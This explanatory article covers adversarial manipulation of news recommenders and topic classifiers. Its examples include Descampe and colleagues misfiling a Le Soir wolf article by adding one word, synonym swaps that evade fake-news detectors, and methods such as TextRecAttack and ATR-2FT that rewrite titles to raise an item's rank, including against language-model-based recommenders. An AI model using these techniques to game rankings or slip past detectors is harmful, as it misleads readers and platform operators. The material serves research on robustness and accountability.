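# Adversarial manipulation of news recommenders and departure from their publicised purpose

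## How a news recommender works and what its operator promises

A news recommender is software that chooses and orders news articles for each reader. Aggregators such as Google News and Microsoft News use one to select from many publishers' articles, and some newspapers use one on their own sites. Operators usually tell the public what the recommender is meant to do, such as find relevant stories or show a range of views, and this statement is its publicised intent. People outside the company control many of the recommender's inputs, including headlines, clicks, accounts and training data. In adversarial manipulation, they arrange these inputs to make the recommender do something else, without changing its code. Such manipulation is one possible cause of a departure from intent, which is any measurable difference between the recommender's behaviour and its publicised intent.

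Descampe, Massart and colleagues use the same comparison to define accountability in *Automated News Recommendation in front of Adversarial Examples*. They call an algorithm accountable when it optimises its publicised criteria. They argue that openness about the criteria is not enough to ensure accountability, because other people can make the system depart from them, and they demonstrate this on articles from the Belgian newspaper Le Soir. Where such manipulation can work depends on how the system handles an article.

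### One article, from label to list

*MIND* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) includes a sample Microsoft News article with a headline about Mike Tomlin, coach of the Pittsburgh Steelers football team, accepting responsibility for his team's role in a brawl with the Cleveland Browns.

The article needs a topic label, in this case "Sports", which Microsoft News editors assign by hand. In the fully automatic system that Descampe and colleagues describe, journalists only define the set of labels, and a trained classifier picks one for each incoming article. A wrong label also affects the reader's preference score, because that system computes the score partly from the label.

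An encoder then turns each word of the headline into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers), adjusts each vector for the words around it, and adds the vectors up with weights to produce a single vector, r, for the article. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural News Recommendation with Attentive Multi-View Learning*, explain the weights with the headline "Rockets End 2018 With A Win", where "Rockets" is more informative than "With". The weights within one headline sum to one, so giving one word more weight leaves less for the others.

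The recommender also represents the reader as a vector, u. It runs every article in the reader's click history, h, through the same encoder and combines the results using another set of weights. An article on the best moments in basketball gets a large weight because mostly sports fans click on it, while a weather forecast gets a small one because everybody clicks on forecasts.

The score is the inner product of the two vectors:

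f(h, x) = u · r

Here x is the article as the model receives it, for example title plus label. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, roughly "sport" and "food", although the entries in real vectors have no such clear meaning. A sports fan might have u = (0.9, 0.1) and the Tomlin article r = (0.8, 0.2), which gives a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A recipe with r = (0.1, 0.7) scores 0.16. The recommender computes this score for every candidate article, sorts the articles by score and shows the top of the list.

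A new headline changes r, but it doesn't change u unless the reader has already clicked on that article. This makes promotional rewriting possible, in which a publisher rewords a headline or article, keeping the facts the same, to make the recommender rank it higher.

A news recommender must also cut the whole catalogue down to a list of candidates before scoring starts. How Microsoft News did this is unknown. Vrijenhoek (2023) notes in *Do you MIND?* that the dataset's creators do not discuss it. In the logs Vrijenhoek examined, the candidate lists averaged 37 articles, and a quarter of the lists had ten or fewer.

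### What the model learns from clicks

The encoder and the weights are trained on click logs. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for News Recommender Systems* (2024) reproduces a few rows of such a log. Shortly after nine in the morning on 11 November 2019, reader U13740, who had three earlier clicks, was shown two articles, N55689 and N35729. The log marks N55689 with a 1, for a click, and N35729 with a 0, for no click.

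For each click, the training procedure draws K other articles that the same reader saw on the same visit and did not click. K is commonly 4. The model scores all five, and the procedure turns the scores into a probability for the clicked one:

p = exp(s⁺) / [exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]

where s⁺ is the score of the clicked article and s₁ to s_K are the scores of the unclicked ones. The loss is −log p, and training adjusts the model to make it small. If the clicked article scores 2 and the others score 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, then p is 0.56 and the loss 0.57. Raise the clicked article's score to 3 and the loss falls to 0.25.

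This formula does not include importance, accuracy or range of views. A model trained only with this formula predicts clicks, whatever the operator has told the public about the model's purpose.

### Why wording counts for more in news than in films or shopping

A film or a pair of shoes stays on offer for months or years, so a recommender can learn from the people who chose it without knowing anything about its description. Most news articles disappear too quickly for this. Wu and colleagues measured the time between an article's first and last appearance in the Microsoft logs and found that more than 84.5% of articles lasted less than two days. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LANCE* that most of the articles a news recommender has to rank were absent from its training data, which is not the case in e-commerce or films. The identification number of such an article carries no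 information, so the model has to rely on the text.

The headline contains most of the information a news recommender needs. When Wu and colleagues gave a model only titles, it scored 66.22 on AUC, an accuracy measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With only article bodies, it scored 66.32, though the average body in the dataset has 585 words and the average title has between eleven and twelve. With titles, abstracts, bodies, categories and named entities together, it scored 67.60. A publisher who rewrites a dozen words in a headline therefore changes an input about as useful to the model as the entire article body.

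This holds for research models that score articles on text and click history, but live services use more signals. Google tells readers that its news algorithms also consider how heavily other outlets are covering a story and how often other sources cite it. A new headline does not directly change either, so the research models' dependence on wording is probably an upper estimate for such a service.

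### MIND and three research models

Much of the evidence on headline attacks comes from one dataset, the Microsoft News Dataset (MIND). It covers 1 million readers, 161,013 English-language articles and about 24 million clicks between 12 October and 22 November 2019. According to *Topic-Centric Explanations for News Recommendation* (2023), the public release contains impression logs only for 9 to 22 November, and only the first of those two weeks has click labels. Attack researchers generally use a reduced version, MIND-small, which has 94,057 readers and 65,238 articles.

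*EB-NeRD* (2024), which presents a competing dataset taken directly from a news publisher, points out that the public version of MIND omits article bodies, records only front-page events, and comes from an aggregator. Vrijenhoek adds that MIND's validation data cover a single day, so researchers cannot use them to study how readers and the recommender change each other over time.

Experiments on MIND repeatedly use three models. All three score articles by the inner product described above, but they take different text as input and build the reader's vector differently.

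| Model | Article text in the original design | Reader's vector |
|---|---|---|
| NAML | title, body, category, subcategory | weighted sum of the clicked articles |
| NRMS | title only | weighted sum, after a step that relates the clicked articles to one another |
| LSTUR | title, topic, subtopic | recent clicks in order, plus a stored vector for the reader's ID |

The attentive multi-view paper introduced NAML. *Neural News Recommendation with Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced NRMS, and *Neural News Recommendation with Long- and Short-term User Representations* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced LSTUR.

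Later researchers keep these models' names but change their inputs. *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against promotional rewriting, gives all three models only the title and category, so its version of NAML never receives an article body. A model that does receive the body would probably react less to a new headline, so attack results on the trimmed version may not carry over to the original.

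### What operators say in public

Google says that Google News aims to "promote original journalism and expose users to diverse perspectives". Microsoft's support page, as Vrijenhoek quotes it, says that "the content we show aligns with our values" and that "crucial information features prominently in our experiences". These are statements about diversity and something like public service. No observation could contradict them as they stand, because they don't define how many perspectives count as diverse, which information is crucial, or how high on the page counts as prominent. A researcher can choose thresholds, but would then be testing the recommender against the researcher's standard rather than the operator's.

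Google's list of ranking factors is only a little better. It has six factors (relevance, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, usability, and location and language) but no weights, so almost any order of articles fits some weighting of them.

Other promises are specific enough to test. Google says that it does not personalise the results in "Full Coverage", the part of Google News that gathers reports on one story. Two accounts with different histories should therefore get the same list if they load it at the same time and in the same place. Google also says, in its consumer information for Google News, that a reader's paid subscription to a publisher raises that publisher's articles in the ranking, while a licensing contract between Google and a publisher has no effect on it. Two accounts that differ only in the subscription are enough to test the subscription claim. The licensing claim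 is harder to check from outside, because publishers with contracts may also differ from the rest in size and quality, and either could explain a higher rank.

Google also says its news algorithms are "not designed to use" political leanings, ad sales or commercial relationships, or personal information. Because this describes only what the designers intended, it would still be true if a ranking came to favour one political side unintentionally because readers of that side click more. Anyone testing the claim about personal information would also have to find out what Google means by the term, since the same page lists the reader's interests as a ranking factor.

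### Four causes of a departure

A news recommender may depart from its publicised purpose for several reasons. The operator may have built something other than what it describes, such as a system with a hidden bonus for commercial partners (undisclosed design). The system may have an ordinary fault, such as a classifier that files football under economics. The data or the training objective may conflict with the stated purpose even though everyone involved acted in good faith. Or outsiders may have manipulated the inputs. A reader whose feed fills up with celebrity stories cannot tell which of these happened, and each requires a different remedy.

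Vrijenhoek's study measured a departure that arose from the data and training objective, without an attacker. News and finance, which Vrijenhoek groups as hard news, made up 36% of all articles in the dataset and 30% of the candidate lists. LSTUR and NRMS, two models trained to predict clicks, reduced that share to 26% and 25% in their top eight recommendations. Hard news made up 27% of readers' clicks, so the models' recommendations roughly matched the clicks they were trained to predict.

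The candidate selection cut the share of hard news by about six percentage points before either model had scored anything, which was more than the models cut afterwards. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how that selection worked, so the drop could result from its design as easily as from the data. NRMS did favour news in the first position, placing a news article there in 28% of lists, although news made up 23% of the candidates. Whether "crucial information" features prominently in such a list therefore depends on whether one looks at the first position or the first eight. These figures come from research code run on the logs of one day, 15 November 2019, so they describe click-trained models more than the live Microsoft service.

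### Who can interfere, and with what

| Who | What they control | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | wording of its own headlines, abstracts and articles | how its articles fare in the feed, seldom the model |
| Operator of fake readers | clicks, votes, follows and accounts | what the feed shows those accounts |
| Contributor of training data | some of the articles, labels or logs that the model learns from | its own share of the data |
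| Insider | code, parameters, labels, candidate selection | most or all of the system |

A fake reader is an account or automated client that someone uses to generate clicks, votes or follows in order to influence the ranking. Zhao and colleagues consider attacks by fake readers relatively easy to defend against, because platforms can look for the false accounts. A publisher, however, can rewrite its own headline without using a false account. In the attack that Chen and colleagues define, the publisher can change only titles, not categories, click labels, readers' identities or the list of candidates.

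Changes made by insiders are hard to classify in this scheme. An engineer who secretly alters the code to favour one outlet is manipulating the system, but the same change is undisclosed design if management approved it and did not announce it.

Most outsiders have black-box access at best, meaning that they see a system's outputs but not its code, parameters or data. Attacks in the literature often assume more access. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier rewriting method, ATR-2FT, because its user must know what type of recommender is in place. Their own method, LANCE, requires only the rankings of rewritten versions of 3,000 sample articles, about 4.6% of the articles in MIND-small. A live feed would not supply those rankings, because it shows a reader only the top few dozen items and does not reveal that an article has moved from place 9,000 to place 7,000. A real publisher would more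 likely test rewrites on a research model and hope that the results carry over to the live system. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, results did carry over between research models.

Adversarial examples and data poisoning differ in when the attacker interferes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model misjudges it, while a human reader sees little or no change. The model is unchanged, so restoring the original text restores the original judgement. Data poisoning alters the data the model learns from, so that the trained model behaves differently and continues to do so after the attacker has left.

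Promotional rewriting, like an adversarial example, targets a model that has already been trained, but readers can see the change. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a headline saying that moderate coffee consumption "may benefit heart health", which becomes "Drinking Coffee Can Save Your Heart!" A strict editor would say that the rewrite changes the facts. The categories can also overlap, because a rewritten headline that attracts clicks ends up in the logs and becomes training data if the operator retrains on them.

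### Reading the measures

Suppose a reader receives five articles and clicks on one, B. An attacker wants more readers to see a target article, T, and rewrites its headline. The reader's interests stay the same. Other attacks aim for fewer readers to see the target.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B (clicked) | T |
| 3 | C | B (clicked) |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 | T | D |

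Rank gain is the number of places T climbs, here 5 − 2 = 3. Exposure at K is the average number of target articles in a reader's top K. With K = 3, it rises from 0 to 1 for this reader. Suppose T slips from fourth place to fifth for another reader. The average rank gain over the two readers is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and exposure at 3 after the attack is 0.5. The boost success rate, the share of cases in which the altered article ranks better than its comparison rank, is also 0.5. Chen and colleagues use the article's rank before the rewrite as the comparison rank. Other papers use a different one, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

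Rank gain should be interpreted carefully when the catalogue is large. Zhao and colleagues contrast an article that climbs from place 100 to 60 with one that climbs from 50 to 10. Both gain forty places, but readers who browse the top fifty will rarely see the article at 60. Chen and colleagues rank targets among 42,416 articles, where a gain of several hundred places may not be visible to any reader, so they also report exposure at 50.

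AUC and nDCG measure how well the list fits the reader's clicks. AUC is the share of pairs of one clicked and one unclicked article in which the clicked article ranks higher. Before the attack, B ranks above C, D and T but below A, so AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. After the attack, it is 2/4, or 0.5. On the full MIND test set, NRMS had an AUC of 67.76 on a 0–100 scale, the best of the models Wu and colleagues compared. It ranked the clicked article higher in about two out of three pairs.

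nDCG gives more credit for clicked articles near the top. A clicked article in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1); the credits are summed over the list and divided by the best total that any order could reach. "nDCG@10" counts only the first ten places. With B second, nDCG is 1/log₂3 = 0.63. With B third it is 1/log₂4 = 0.5.

One promoted article in a list of five visibly lowers both figures for that list. But in a test set with tens of thousands of visits, a single target article appears in few of the lists and the averages barely change, so a stable AUC is weak evidence that nobody has manipulated the ranking. A high AUC also does not show that the recommender keeps to its publicised purpose, unless the operator has promised only articles that people will click.

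## A transparent news classifier that small edits can mislead

Descampe and colleagues, engineers and journalism scholars at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, built a small news classifier, knew every detail of how it worked, and confirmed that it sorted most articles by topic as they intended. They then got it to misfile articles by changing a few words. They use this result to support their claim that openness about an algorithm's criteria does not ensure accountability. UCLouvain (2021) announced the paper in March 2021, so the classifier is older and much simpler than the language models a newsroom could now use for the same job.

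### The definition under test

The definition they test comes from computational journalism. In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2015), Diakopoulos made investigating algorithms a task for reporters, an idea he had set out at greater length in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). In the 2014 version, he calls algorithms "objects of human creation" and asks investigators to consider the intent behind their design. If a company keeps its code secret, reporters can reverse-engineer it by feeding in many inputs, recording the outputs and inferring the rule that connects them. Google, for instance, told users that its search box would not suggest completions related to pornography or violence. Diakopoulos ran 110 sex-related words through Google's and Bing's suggestion services. Many of the most obvious words produced no suggestions, but some others did.

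Descampe and colleagues derive their definition of accountability from this work. They consider an algorithm accountable when its criteria match its publicised intent. Accountability then becomes a matter of transparency, because anyone who can see the criteria, through disclosure or reverse engineering, can check whether they match that intent. They define transparency as people's ability to understand the designers' intent, but there is little consensus on the term, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem*. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, proposed a similar standard in 2014 called "loyalty", which includes a duty to inform users about ranking criteria.

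Diakopoulos's position is broader than this definition, so refuting it would not refute his whole position. He warns that a company that discloses too much may open its system to manipulation, and he cites Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He also describes how investigators can misread intent. ProPublica reporters concluded that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign chose which version of an email to send based on the recipient's age, but the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age.

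Ananny and Crawford (2018) had already criticised the ideal of transparency. Descampe and colleagues count ten limits of transparency in that article and focus on the technical ones, noting that engineers with access to every detail of a system sometimes cannot explain the problems it causes. According to Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, Ananny and Crawford hold that people and algorithms produce transparency together in a particular setting, rather than it being a property of a model. Kemper and Kolkman add that published code makes nobody accountable unless a critical audience understands it.

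These critics doubt that anyone can achieve full transparency, or that it would do much good without the right audience. Descampe and colleagues assume perfect transparency for the sake of argument and ask whether it would be enough.

### Refuting a definition with one case

The method comes from cryptography. Cryptographers propose a definition of security, look for a system that meets it and is still insecure, and repair the definition when they find one. Suppose somebody defines an encryption scheme as secure if an eavesdropper cannot work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message in plain text meets this definition, because the eavesdropper learns nothing about the key. Nobody would use such a scheme, but its existence shows that the definition is wrong.

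For accountability, the argument runs as follows:

1. An algorithm is accountable if its criteria match its publicised intent (the definition under test).
2. A certain news classifier has criteria that match its publicised intent.
3. An outsider can make this classifier depart from that intent by editing articles, without touching its code.
4. From a reader's point of view, a classifier that outsiders can steer is not accountable.
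5. The definition therefore counts as accountable a system that is not.

The experiment supports steps 2 and 3. Step 4 is a judgement about what "accountable" should mean. A critic could reject it by arguing that the operator is responsible for the design and the attacker for the attack, and that the operator was accountable throughout. This objection is less convincing if the operator could easily have found out how small an edit can mislead the classifier.

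A critic could also question how strictly to read step 1. If an operator promises that articles about national affairs will appear under National, with no exceptions, then a misfiled article breaks the promise whoever caused it, and the original definition does not need to change. The counter-example succeeds against a weaker reading, on which an algorithm counts as accountable once it has passed a test on ordinary articles. Descampe and colleagues describe their target in this way, as a match between intent and behaviour "in a controlled environment". They add to the definition a statement of which inputs the promise covers.

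### The classifier and its accuracy

A web crawler collected their articles from the French-language website of Le Soir between August 2018 and January 2019, along with the label that each article's author had chosen: World, National, Economy, Culture, Sports, Media or Others. Descampe and colleagues report more than 5,000 articles in total, but their counts by label (104 for Media and between 500 and 800 for each of the other six) add up to 4,904 at most.

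They removed punctuation, reduced words to their stems and compared three classifiers. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs under each label in the training articles, then picks the label that makes a new article's words most probable. Their multilayer perceptron is a small neural network with layers of 141, 31 and 7 units. Both take an article as a "bag of words", a count of how often each of 20,000 dictionary words occurs in it, without the word order. The third classifier, a recurrent neural network, processes the words in order and updates a summary of the text processed so far.

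The researchers measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. They split the articles into five parts, trained each classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Naive Bayes and the multilayer perceptron each labelled 85% of the articles correctly, and the recurrent network 80%. Always guessing the most common label would have been correct for 16%. The recurrent network may have had too little training data, since it had about 3.7 million trainable parameters and only about 4,000 articles to learn from.

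Descampe and colleagues conclude that the classifiers label articles nearly as well as journalists would, and so satisfy the transparency definition. This comparison is a little generous, because the journalists' labels are treated as correct, which automatically gives journalists a score of 100%, and the experiment did not measure how often two journalists would choose the same label for the same article. With an error rate of 15%, the classifiers also mislabel about one article in seven without any attacker, so a reader who finds a mislabelled article has little reason to suspect manipulation.

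### How one neutral word reverses a decision

Naive Bayes is simple enough to work through by hand. For each label c, it computes

P(c) × P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c) × … × P(wₙ | c)

where P(c) is the share of training articles with that label, and P(w | c) is the frequency of the word w in those articles. It assigns the label with the largest product. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as if it occurred independently of the others.

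The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that National and Economy are the only labels and have the same number of training articles, so P(c) cancels out. The three words that matter in the article are "minister", "wolf" and "subsidy".

| Word | Uses per 10,000 words, National | Uses per 10,000 words, Economy | National ÷ Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| minister | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 1 | 3 |
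| subsidy | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| normally (added by the attacker) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

Before the attack, the ratios multiply to 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, so National is 1.2 times as probable as Economy and the classifier files the article under National. The attacker then adds "normally", which Economy articles in this example use slightly more often. The ratio falls to 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8, and the classifier moves the article to Economy. Few readers would connect "normally" with economics, but the classifier uses only word counts.

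One word was enough because the article was already close to the border between the two labels. Each added "normally" divides the ratio of their probabilities by 1.5, so if National had been 100 times as probable as the other label, the attacker would have needed to add the word twelve times (1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130).

Rare words can have a much larger effect. Descampe and colleagues add 0.09 to every word count, because otherwise a word that never occurred under a label would reduce that label's probability to zero. Suppose a word occurs three times in the Economy training articles and never in the National ones, and the two sets are equal in total length. Adding that word once to an article multiplies the odds of Economy over National by 3.09/0.09, or about 34, although three occurrences could easily be chance. With 20,000 dictionary words and about 4,000 training articles,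 many words probably have counts this low.

Descampe and colleagues expect the frequencies of neutral words to even out between labels as the training set grows, which would make this kind of attack harder. They also expect more advanced classifiers to pick up other habits that an attacker could imitate. For example, sports journalists may write shorter sentences than culture journalists.

### The wolf article

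Descampe and colleagues' main example is a report about preventive measures against wolf attacks. A minister had announced subsidies that would cover 80% of what livestock breeders spent on enclosures. Naive Bayes and the multilayer perceptron both correctly classified the article as National. When they changed the beginning of one sentence from "This new regulation" to "Normally, this new regulation" (translated from the French), naive Bayes classified the article as Economy.

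A separate edit changed a phrase about breeders from "equip their land with a pen" to "equip themselves with a pen around their field". The multilayer perceptron then classified the article as Sports.

The move to Economy is a small error, because the article is about subsidies and investments and Economy was one of the two wrong labels closest to it before the edit. A reader who found it there might not object. Sports is plainly wrong and was the most distant label, but the edit that moves the article there relies on the word "field", which Descampe and colleagues admit is less neutral because it is common in sports reports.

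They found this article by manually searching for cases where small, inconspicuous edits worked, so the example shows that such articles exist but not how common they are.

### How much text an attacker has to change

Descampe and colleagues calculated how much of every correctly labelled article an attacker would have to change to make the classifier assign it each of the six wrong labels. They used one measure for an article's distance from a label and another for the size of the change.

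To measure an article's distance from a label, they added up how frequently each of its words appears in the articles with that label. A higher sum means a closer label. The sum is only a rough guide to the classifier's decisions, because naive Bayes multiplies frequencies instead of adding them. In the invented example above, the original three words sum to 27 for National and 31 for Economy, so Economy counts as closer even though naive Bayes chooses National.

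The size of the change, or perturbation, is the smallest number of words an attacker must add or remove to reach the target label, as a share of the article's length. To find it, Descampe and colleagues looked for the words with the greatest effect and computed how many times the attacker would have to add or remove them. Nobody wrote or read the edited articles. An article edited to include the same word twelve more times will look strange to any reader.

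For naive Bayes, the results were as follows. The word counts assume an article of 500 words.

| Target label | Change that misclassifies half of the articles | Change that is enough for some articles |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | about 6% (30 words) | under 1% (fewer than 5 words) |
| Most distant | about 15% (75 words) | under 3% (fewer than 15 words) |

The multilayer perceptron gave similar results. An attacker who could change 6% of every article and accepted any wrong label could reduce the accuracy of naive Bayes from 85% to about 42%.

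The averages for each pair of labels show which label changes are easy. In the table below, rows give the correct label, columns give the label the attacker wants, and the figures are percentages of the article.

| From / to | World | National | Economy | Culture | Media | Sports | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 9.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| National | 8.9 | – | 7.1 | 13.1 | 10.8 | 14.0 | 7.7 |
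| Economy | 11.1 | 8.4 | – | 13.8 | 13.3 | 16.2 | 10.9 |
| Culture | 12.8 | 11.4 | 12.8 | – | 10.6 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| Media | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 14.4 | – | 17.6 | 13.8 |
| Sports | 16.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 17.3 | – | 17.3 |
| Others | 6.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.2 | – |

Articles with any other label are hardest to move into Sports, and moving an article out of Sports takes a change of at least 16.9% on average. This fits the idea that sports reports have their own vocabulary. Articles labelled Others are the easiest to move, presumably because they cover many topics. Descampe and colleagues also see Culture and Media as a cluster, but the figures support this in only one direction. Moving a Culture article to Media takes a 10.6% change, while moving a Media article to Culture takes 14.4%, more than moving it to Economy or National. The Media figures are based on at most 104 articles.

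Moving an article from National to Economy requires changing 7.1% of its words on average, or about 35 words in a 500-word article. The wolf article needed a one-word change, so it is far from typical.

### From a counter-example to a practical risk

Descampe and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their example is artificial. They reply that a definition is supposed to hold in general, so one failure invalidates it, even if such failures are rare and have no practical importance.

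This reply is sound as a matter of definition, but it does not establish how much danger a working news site faces. Descampe and colleagues accept this, calling the risk qualitative and leaving designers to measure it in their own systems. They do not claim that adversarial examples are a critical threat to every use of machine learning.

The experiment did not test whether people notice the edits. Changing 6% of a 500-word article means changing thirty words, or roughly one per sentence, which an attentive editor would probably notice. But Descampe and colleagues point out that the number of changed words does not by itself determine how noticeable the edits are, because many changes to neutral words may be harder to spot than a few changes to striking ones. It is therefore difficult to say whether 6% is a little or a lot without asking readers.

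Descampe and colleagues also left out the part of the system that matches articles to readers, because it would have required personal data, so they did not measure whether a mislabelled article reaches more, fewer or different readers. The effect would depend on how much weight the recommender gives to the label. Where editors assign labels by hand, as they did at Microsoft News, this attack could change the label only by fooling the editor.

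It is also unclear who would carry out such an attack, since a newspaper that classifies its own articles can change the label. The attack makes more sense for a publisher whose articles an aggregator labels automatically, or for an outside contributor, such as a company whose press release a newspaper prints. Either would first have to find the right words without seeing the classifier's word counts.

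*Can Fake News Detection be Accountable* describes a related experiment from the same university, which tested whether software could produce the edits. Bogaert, Carbonnelle and colleagues trained classifiers to separate 3,500 articles from blacklisted websites from 3,500 articles in The New York Times and The Guardian. They then had a program replace words with synonyms in 100 test articles. This reversed the classification of 32% of the articles by a logistic regression classifier (a simple model that weighs individual words) and of 22% by a recurrent network. Some replacements were clumsy. One turned "Girl Guides" into "Woman guides", which a reader would notice.

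Bogaert and colleagues also edited five articles by hand and succeeded with all of them, changing at most 15 words in each. In a satirical piece about Hillary Clinton, they replaced "Hillary" with "Mrs" and "orderly" with "neat". The recurrent network's estimate of the probability that the article was fake fell from 65% to 45%, so the network labelled it "reliable". They identified the influential words in part by removing words one at a time and watching the estimate change. This method doesn't require access to the model's parameters, but it does require access to the classifier's estimates, which a news feed does not show readers.

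These success rates probably don't carry over to topic labels. Bogaert and colleagues argue that fake news is an easier target because it has no clear definition, so an attacker can change loaded words without making the article look wrongly labelled. An attacker who wants a wolf report filed under Sports has to rely mostly on neutral words, since any reader can tell what the article is about.

### Robust accountability

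Descampe and colleagues propose a stronger definition, robust accountability, which requires an algorithm to keep to its publicised intent even when other people control the data it classifies, filters or ranks. They also require transparency, and do not claim that the two requirements together are sufficient. They treat accountability as only one condition for fairness. An algorithm could follow its publicised criteria perfectly, even under attack, and those criteria could still be unfair.

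The proposal needs a limit on what the attacker may do. If someone rewrites the wolf report as a football report, the label ought to change. One way to state the requirement more exactly is to write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives article x, and y(x) for the label that a journalist would give it. An ordinary accuracy test asks whether

f(x) = y(x)

for most articles in a sample. A robustness test would ask whether

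f(x′) = y(x)

for every edited version x′ that a journalist would still label y(x). This is much harder to establish. No tester can go through every possible edit, and deciding which edits are allowed takes human judgement. Descampe and colleagues do not set such a limit, and they knew of no method that gave strong guarantees, although they mention votes among several models and training on adversarial examples as partial remedies.

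Transparency can make robustness harder to achieve. Someone who knows a classifier's word frequencies can look up which neutral words lean towards Economy instead of having to experiment. The literature on accountability raises the same concern. de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, lists "gaming the system" among the objections to full transparency. Kemper and Kolkman relay a warning that complete openness about code may help malicious users, and note that even Reddit, which they count among the most transparent companies, kept part of its code closed for this reason.

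The risk depends on which details the operator discloses. A full list of word frequencies would be very useful to an attacker, while a statement that the classifier sorts articles by topic would be almost useless. Yet keeping the list secret offers limited protection. Descampe and colleagues collected their articles and labels from a public website, and an attacker could do the same, train a copy of the classifier, and look for words that mislead the copy. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which adversarial examples made for one model also misled others. The Clinton article suggests that this transfer can be incomplete. The two edits that misled the recurrent network lowered the logistic regression's estimate that the article was fake from 90% to 55%, so the model still classified it as fake. Changing that result required a different second edit, from "advisor" to "minister".

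### Journalists and legal responsibility

Descampe and colleagues see no technical guarantee, so they want people to remain in charge and recommend treating algorithms as "decision helpers" rather than "decision makers". In a newsroom, journalists can check the data, test the classifier and overrule it before its output reaches readers. This check matters because such an attack, unlike a physical accident, may leave no obvious damage to investigate.

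Journalists could also use adversarial examples in their own investigations. By submitting slightly edited copies of articles along with the originals, a reporter would discover how easily a classifier changes its answer. Tests on ordinary articles alone would show that it is right 85% of the time and reveal no sign of manipulation. This method extends Diakopoulos's reverse engineering, which already consists of varying the inputs and observing the outputs.

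Descampe and colleagues also argue that the law must assign responsibility when technical measures fail. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson similarly considers the focus on opaque algorithms too narrow, because accountability is a social practice. For the wolf article, a court would have to choose between the person who added "Normally", the newspaper that relied on the classifier, and perhaps a supplier that trained it. Descampe and colleagues do not work out how to divide this responsibility, and a court would struggle to infer bad intent from one ordinary adverb.

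Human checks on labels are practical for a single newspaper. The crawler collected fewer than 30 articles a day from Le Soir, so an editor could check the labels in a few minutes. The editor would catch a report about wolves labelled Sports, but might miss one labelled Economy. Checking labels would not help against a publisher who rewrites the headline to raise the article's score without changing the topic.

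## Experiments that rewrite headlines to raise their rank

A publisher can make an article rank higher by rewording its headline, without changing its topic label. The recommender computes its score from the words of the headline, so describing the same event in different words changes the score. Researchers first exploited this with shop products. In 2024 they were swapping single words in product titles, and by 2025 they were training language models to rewrite news headlines to raise their rank.

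### Swapping words in product titles

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked recommenders built on language models by changing the Amazon titles of beauty products, toys and sports goods. In their method, which later papers call TextRecAttack, a program changes a title, queries the recommender for new scores, keeps the change if the product's average score across users rises, and tries again. The researchers used four existing tools to propose changes. Two insert typos or punctuation marks, and the other two, including TextFooler, replace words with synonyms or with words that fit the context.

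After TextFooler changed three or four words per title, the target products appeared in users' top 50 five to six times as often on RecFormer, one of the four recommenders. For beauty products, the share of users with a given target in their top 50 rose from 0.46% to 2.84%. This took about 104 queries per title.

Two simpler methods did much worse on RecFormer. Adding words such as "great" or "best" to the end of a title did not change exposure for toys and reduced it by about 15% for the other two groups. Asking GPT-3.5 to make the titles more attractive raised exposure by between 4% and 27%. The recommender therefore does not necessarily give high scores to wording that appeals to people, and the large gains came from querying it repeatedly.

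Few attackers could do this outside a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large live service so often is hard. It is harder still with news, because the search has to start again for every title and most articles disappear within two days. Zhao and colleagues left TextRecAttack out of their comparison because the attacker they model has no feedback on a news article before publishing it.

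### Training a language model to write for the ranking

An attacker can avoid repeating the search by training a language model on the results. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, did this with product and film descriptions. Their method, ATR-2FT, trains a small language model in two phases. In the first, the model trains on the descriptions in the catalogue until it produces text in the same style. The second phase adds a penalty for every user u and target item i in a sample:

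max(R(u) − score(u, i) + λ, 0)

R(u) is the highest score the recommender gives any item for that user, and λ is a margin, set to 0.01. If the top item scores 4.80 and the target 4.30, the penalty is 0.51. Raising the target's score to 4.80 reduces the penalty to 0.01. Training minimises this penalty together with the ordinary language-model loss, which keeps the text readable.

The calculation requires knowing how each small change in the text affects the score, which takes access to the recommender's parameters. An attacker without access can train a substitute that imitates the recommender's scores and optimise the text against that. On Amazon books, with the most vulnerable of four recommenders, the mean rank of the targets improved from 542.5 to 366 with full access and to 385 with a substitute. FDSA, a recommender that relies heavily on each item's identification number, was much harder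 to manipulate. With it, the mean rank improved from 550 to 515 with full access and to 540 with a substitute. News recommenders don't have this protection, because most of the articles they rank are new.

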